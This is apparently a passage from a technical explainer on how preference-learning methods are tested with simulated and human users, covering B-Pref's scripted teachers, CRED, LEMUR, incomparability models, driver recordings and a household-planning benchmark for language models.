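In a windy environment, these labels would also confuse the robot's choices with luck. If a gust blew a careful robot towards a wall, the recording would get a risk-tolerant label, much as a lucky gamble gets a high return in the recordings for Decision Transformer. An experimenter could avoid this by running each recorded policy many times in the wind and labelling it with the CVaR of its total cost. The dial would then control how much bad luck the user will accept, as well as how close the robot passes to obstacles.

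## Who stands in for the user in these tests?

In most experiments, a program stands in for the user and works through a list of values for a caution setting like MoMo's. This simulated user is a formula, so the tester can query it thousands of times, which would tire a person. Because she knows exactly which preferences the formula encodes, she can also calculate how well a planner satisfied them.

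The simplest stand-in is a set of weights given directly to the planner, like the 30 weight vectors that de las Heras Molins and colleagues gave their Tetris agent. This tests whether a planner follows a preference it already knows. A scripted teacher makes the task harder by keeping its weights hidden. It picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the learner has to work out from these choices what the user wants. Some scripted teachers also make mistakes, as people do. Asking real people is most realistic, but then nobody can look up the right answer.

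### How a scripted teacher chooses

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for learning from such choices. Their teachers are variations on the Bradley-Terry model, the 1952 formula for paired comparisons that Mu and colleagues also used to learn their highway reward. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the total rewards of the two clips under the teacher's hidden reward function, the probability that it picks clip 1 is

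$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_0} + e^{\beta R_1}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliable the teacher is. Suppose the totals are 2 for clip 0 and 3 for clip 1. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher picks clip 1 with probability 0.73. With $\beta = 3$ the probability is 0.95, and with $\beta = 0$ the teacher tosses a coin. The units of the reward matter as much as $\beta$. If the experimenter multiplies every reward by ten, the teacher with $\beta = 1$ almost never errs.

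B-Pref has one perfect teacher and five that depart from it in a single way:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Noisy | Follows the formula above with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip reaches a minimum total |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
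| Short-sighted | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip |

In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well when the teacher's answers were correct, but often poorly when the teacher was noisy or made mistakes. On harder tasks, such as walking on four legs, teachers that skipped some comparisons or called some ties were more useful than the oracle. The oracle picks a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, so the learner is probably fitting a difference that hardly exists.

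### When luck makes a bad decision look good

All of these teachers judge what happened in a clip, so they can't tell a good decision from a lucky one. Suppose staying behind another car scores 0, while overtaking it on a blind bend gains 10 points 80% of the time and otherwise causes a crash that loses 100 points. Overtaking loses 12 points on average, so the driver should stay behind, even though a clip of a successful overtake scores higher.

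An oracle that compares one clip of overtaking with one of staying behind picks the overtaking clip 80% of the time. A learner that assigns reward to the decision will therefore give overtaking the higher reward. More comparisons don't help, because the oracle will still pick overtaking in about 80% of them.

A learner that detects the crash can penalize it instead. But the oracle's answers only rank a clean pass above staying behind, and staying behind above a crash. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fit that ranking, and they make overtaking worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0 for staying behind, so the learner still overtakes. It needs a measure of how bad a crash is, which it could get by asking, for example, whether the user would rather crash or lose 50 points by arriving late.

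A less reliable teacher can supply this information. With $\beta = 0.02$, the teacher prefers the clean pass to staying behind 55% of the time, and staying behind to a crash 88% of the time. The log odds are 0.2 and 2, which gives the learner the correct ratio of 1 to 10.

The problem arises only when transitions are random, as does Decision Transformer's imitation of lucky gambles. An experimenter can avoid the problem by replaying each decision many times and having the teacher compare the average results.

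### Choosing the questions

In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the learner designs its own questions. It keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible weights and updates it after each answer, using the Bradley-Terry formula. To design the next question, it draws several very different sets of weights and finds the best behaviour for each. It then shows the user the pair of behaviours whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. It also chooses the conditions for the comparison, such as a wind power between 1 and 20 in Lunar Lander.

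In Lunar Lander, ten simulated users had different preferences about how fast the craft descends and from which side it approaches the pad. Tung and colleagues created them by sorting 1,000 random weight vectors into ten clusters and using each cluster's centre as one user's weights. The score was the correlation between a user's true reward and the learner's estimate of it, over a grid of possible outcomes. In Lunar Lander the correlation passed 0.95 within four questions and ended at 0.998. It ended at 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and at 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing between road surfaces. A competing method, whose questions covered small variations on its current best guess, levelled off at about 0.6.

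The Lunar Lander result is less impressive than it looks. With two features, only the direction of the weights affects the correlation, so the learner only has to find one angle. Four well-chosen answers can narrow 360 degrees to 22.5, which is enough for a correlation of about 0.98 if the two features vary equally. The wind only serves to produce informative clips. The users had no preference about risk, and the score measures the estimated reward rather than the landings.

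Tung and colleagues also ran a study with 25 people, using only the coffee and delivery tasks. Each participant answered six questions per task for each method. The median correlations were:

| Questions | Coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two methods on the coffee task was not statistically significant. Participants rated CRED's questions as easier to answer. But the experimenters had told them to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This gave the experimenters a true reward to compare the answers with, though it also meant the participants were acting out someone else's preferences.

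### Two teachers who disagree

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) tests a learner that serves two scripted teachers with conflicting weights. The learner fits a separate reward network to each teacher's answers and trains six policies on different mixtures of the two learned rewards. Each teacher then gets the policy that suits it best.

One task in Teoh and colleagues' benchmark is a version of Lunar Lander with four objectives. Both teachers give shaping a weight of 0.6 and landing a weight of 0.05. The first gives main-engine fuel 0.3 and side-engine fuel 0.05, and the second reverses those two weights. The paper describes the first teacher as wanting stable landings and the second as wanting to save fuel, but their weights differ only in which engine's fuel to save. With the usual rewards of 100 for landing and −100 for crashing, the landing objective makes a crash only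 10 points worse than a landing for either teacher. Each clip lasts 50 steps, or one second of flight, so most clips don't show how the flight ends. The task therefore tests a compromise about fuel, not one between a cautious user and a daring user.

The closest rival is Mu and colleagues' method, which trains one reward network on both teachers' answers. The last two columns give the rank correlation between learned and true rewards:

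| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Mu | Correlation, LEMUR | Correlation, Mu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 11,000 | 10,900 | – | – |
| Hopper | 3.67 million | 2.27 million | 0.945 | 0.512 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | 2.40 million | 3.03 million | 0.520 | 0.231 |

Hopper is the only environment where the difference in hypervolume is clearly larger than the variation between the five training seeds. LEMUR's advantage looks larger in the learning curves, but they plot each teacher's best result from the last nine training episodes. In a task with random outcomes, using the best result would count luck as part of a method's performance.

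Two simpler agents, one that pooled all the answers and one that maximised the average of the two learned rewards, made almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues blame the merging of conflicting preferences. That explanation is puzzling for the averaging agent, because the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. On HalfCheetah, the teachers weight speed and energy (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so the average weights them equally, which is a sensible compromise. The averaging agent also lacked the shared experience that LEMUR's six policies learn from. Removing that sharing hurt LEMUR more than removing either of two other components.

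LEMUR coped fairly well when the experimenters reversed up to 15% of the answers. On HalfCheetah, it also kept more than 90% of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards, even with weights as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each teacher there answered 3,900 questions by default. In a test with human teachers, the authors were the teachers, one wanting fast running and the other calm movement. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, so 3,900 would take up to ten hours at that pace. The agent trained only on the first person's answers developed a bounding stride, the one trained only on the second's developed a low crouch, and LEMUR found a gait in between. The authors knew the method well, so the test shows that human answers can work, but not how well other people's would.

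### When the user won't choose

A user may be unable to choose between two clips, like the garden owner Bob, who left two outcomes unranked. B-Pref's skipping teacher discards such questions. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat the inability to choose as information. Their user can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer when each option is much better on a different objective.

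They extend the Bradley-Terry model to produce these answers. Let $\delta_i$ be the first option's lead on objective $i$ and $\bar\delta$ the average lead. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$:

$$\text{first: } \tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i \qquad \text{second: } -\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i \qquad \text{equal: } a \qquad \text{incomparable: } b + c\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}$$

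With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, the user picks the first option with probability 0.88 if it leads by 3 on both speed and safety. If it leads by 3 on speed but trails by 3 on safety, the user calls the options incomparable with probability 0.95.

Drago and colleagues prove that the extra answer makes learning harder. Reward learning is easiest when the training error is a convex function of the differences in value, because the learner then can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. With two or more objectives, no sensible model of the four answers has this property. Suppose a model gives "incomparable" a probability of 0.9 when the differences are (10, −10) and when they are (−10, 10). Convexity would require the probability to be at least 0.9 at the midpoint, (0, 0), where "equal" should be the most likely answer.

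They also prove limits on what the learner can infer from the answers under their model. The learner can always recover the sum of the user's objectives. With two objectives, it can also recover how they conflict, up to a scale factor, but it can't tell which is speed and which is safety. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the answers equally well. So if a user later asks for a weight of 0.8 on safety, somebody first has to tell the system which learned objective is safety.

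### Recordings of real drivers

People can also reveal their preferences by doing the task themselves. In a 2024 study, Sang Ho Lee and colleagues had 47 people play an overtaking game built on highway-env. Each drove a car on a three-lane road and scored points at a rate that rose with the square of the car's speed. An episode ended when the player crashed, ran out of fuel or passed every other car.

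Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's reward function from such recordings, but the same driving can have several explanations. Someone who races up behind a slow car may love speed, or may not have been looking far enough ahead. The standard method assumes that people plan ahead without limit. In November 2026, Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, reanalysed the recordings with a model in which foresight varies between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds depending on the traffic.

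All the participants faced the same 22 traffic scenarios, and Kim and colleagues kept four of the scenarios for testing. Their model predicted the driver's next action correctly 71.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the standard method. However, plain imitation, which infers no reward, was correct 79.4% of the time, and so was a simple rule based on the time to a collision.

People who reported acting more on impulse showed larger changes in inferred foresight when a car was close ahead. The correlation was 0.29, or 0.42 after allowing for differences in game score. This is weak evidence of a personal trait, because repeated training runs gave quite different values for the same people.

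Reward functions inferred from these 47 drivers would still make more realistic test users than random weights. But players lost only points when they crashed in the game, so they may have taken more risks than they would on a real road.

### Drivers with modelled traits

*HMIway-env* (2022), by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, adds human traits to the driver of the main car in highway-env. The experimenter can make the driver more cautious by enlarging the other cars in the driver's observations, so that they seem closer. The driver can also become distracted at random and repeat the last action, much like sticky actions in Atari games. The third trait is the driver's willingness to accept alerts from the car.

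Suppose that at each step, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability 0.2 and a distracted driver recovers with probability 0.8. The driver is then distracted 20% of the time. An alert temporarily lowers the first probability and raises the second by the same amount. If she is barely willing to listen and the amount is 0.1, she is distracted 10% of the time while the effect lasts. If the amount is 1, she stays fully attentive. A system that gives alerts has to weigh this benefit against annoying her.

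To check the model, Gopinath and colleagues showed 500 people with US driving licences eight short videos, one for each combination of two levels of caution and four levels of distraction. Raters generally found distracted driving less safe, but there were exceptions. On a scale from 1 (very risky) to 4 (not at all risky), the cautious driver scored 1.76 with a distraction probability of 0.2 and 3.14 with 0.4. Gopinath and colleagues attribute the low score to a lane change that looked dangerous. Each video showed only one random run of a driver, so a single unlucky moment could outweigh the trait the video was meant to show.

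### Language models in simulated homes

In *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Preference-based Planning benchmark, in which a model watches a few demonstrations of how a user likes household tasks done and then has to do a similar task that way. The benchmark has 50 scenes, 290 preferences and 5,000 test cases. The preferences range from how full to pour a cup to whether to cook before cleaning. A rule-based planner generates all the demonstrations, so the users are again programs.

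The score is an edit distance, the number of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's list of actions into a reference list. GPT-4, which read the demonstrations as text, had an average distance of 20.0 when it planned directly from them, 9.3 when it first named the preference, and 6.2 when the experimenters supplied the correct name. Inferring the preference was therefore a large part of the difficulty. All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

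The scenes and objects vary at random between cases, but the benchmark doesn't describe any randomness in the results of actions, and scripts carry out each movement. Its score would also work poorly if results were random, because if the robot dropped an apple and sensibly picked it up again, the extra actions would count as errors.

*AdaPlanBench* (2026) evaluates how language-model agents adapt their plans to constraints from the world and the user. A constraint is simpler than a trade-off, because a plan either meets it or doesn't. The four-tile Frozen Lake would be enough for a first test of trade-offs under uncertainty. The tester could describe the ice and each user's penalties in words, then check which route the model takes.
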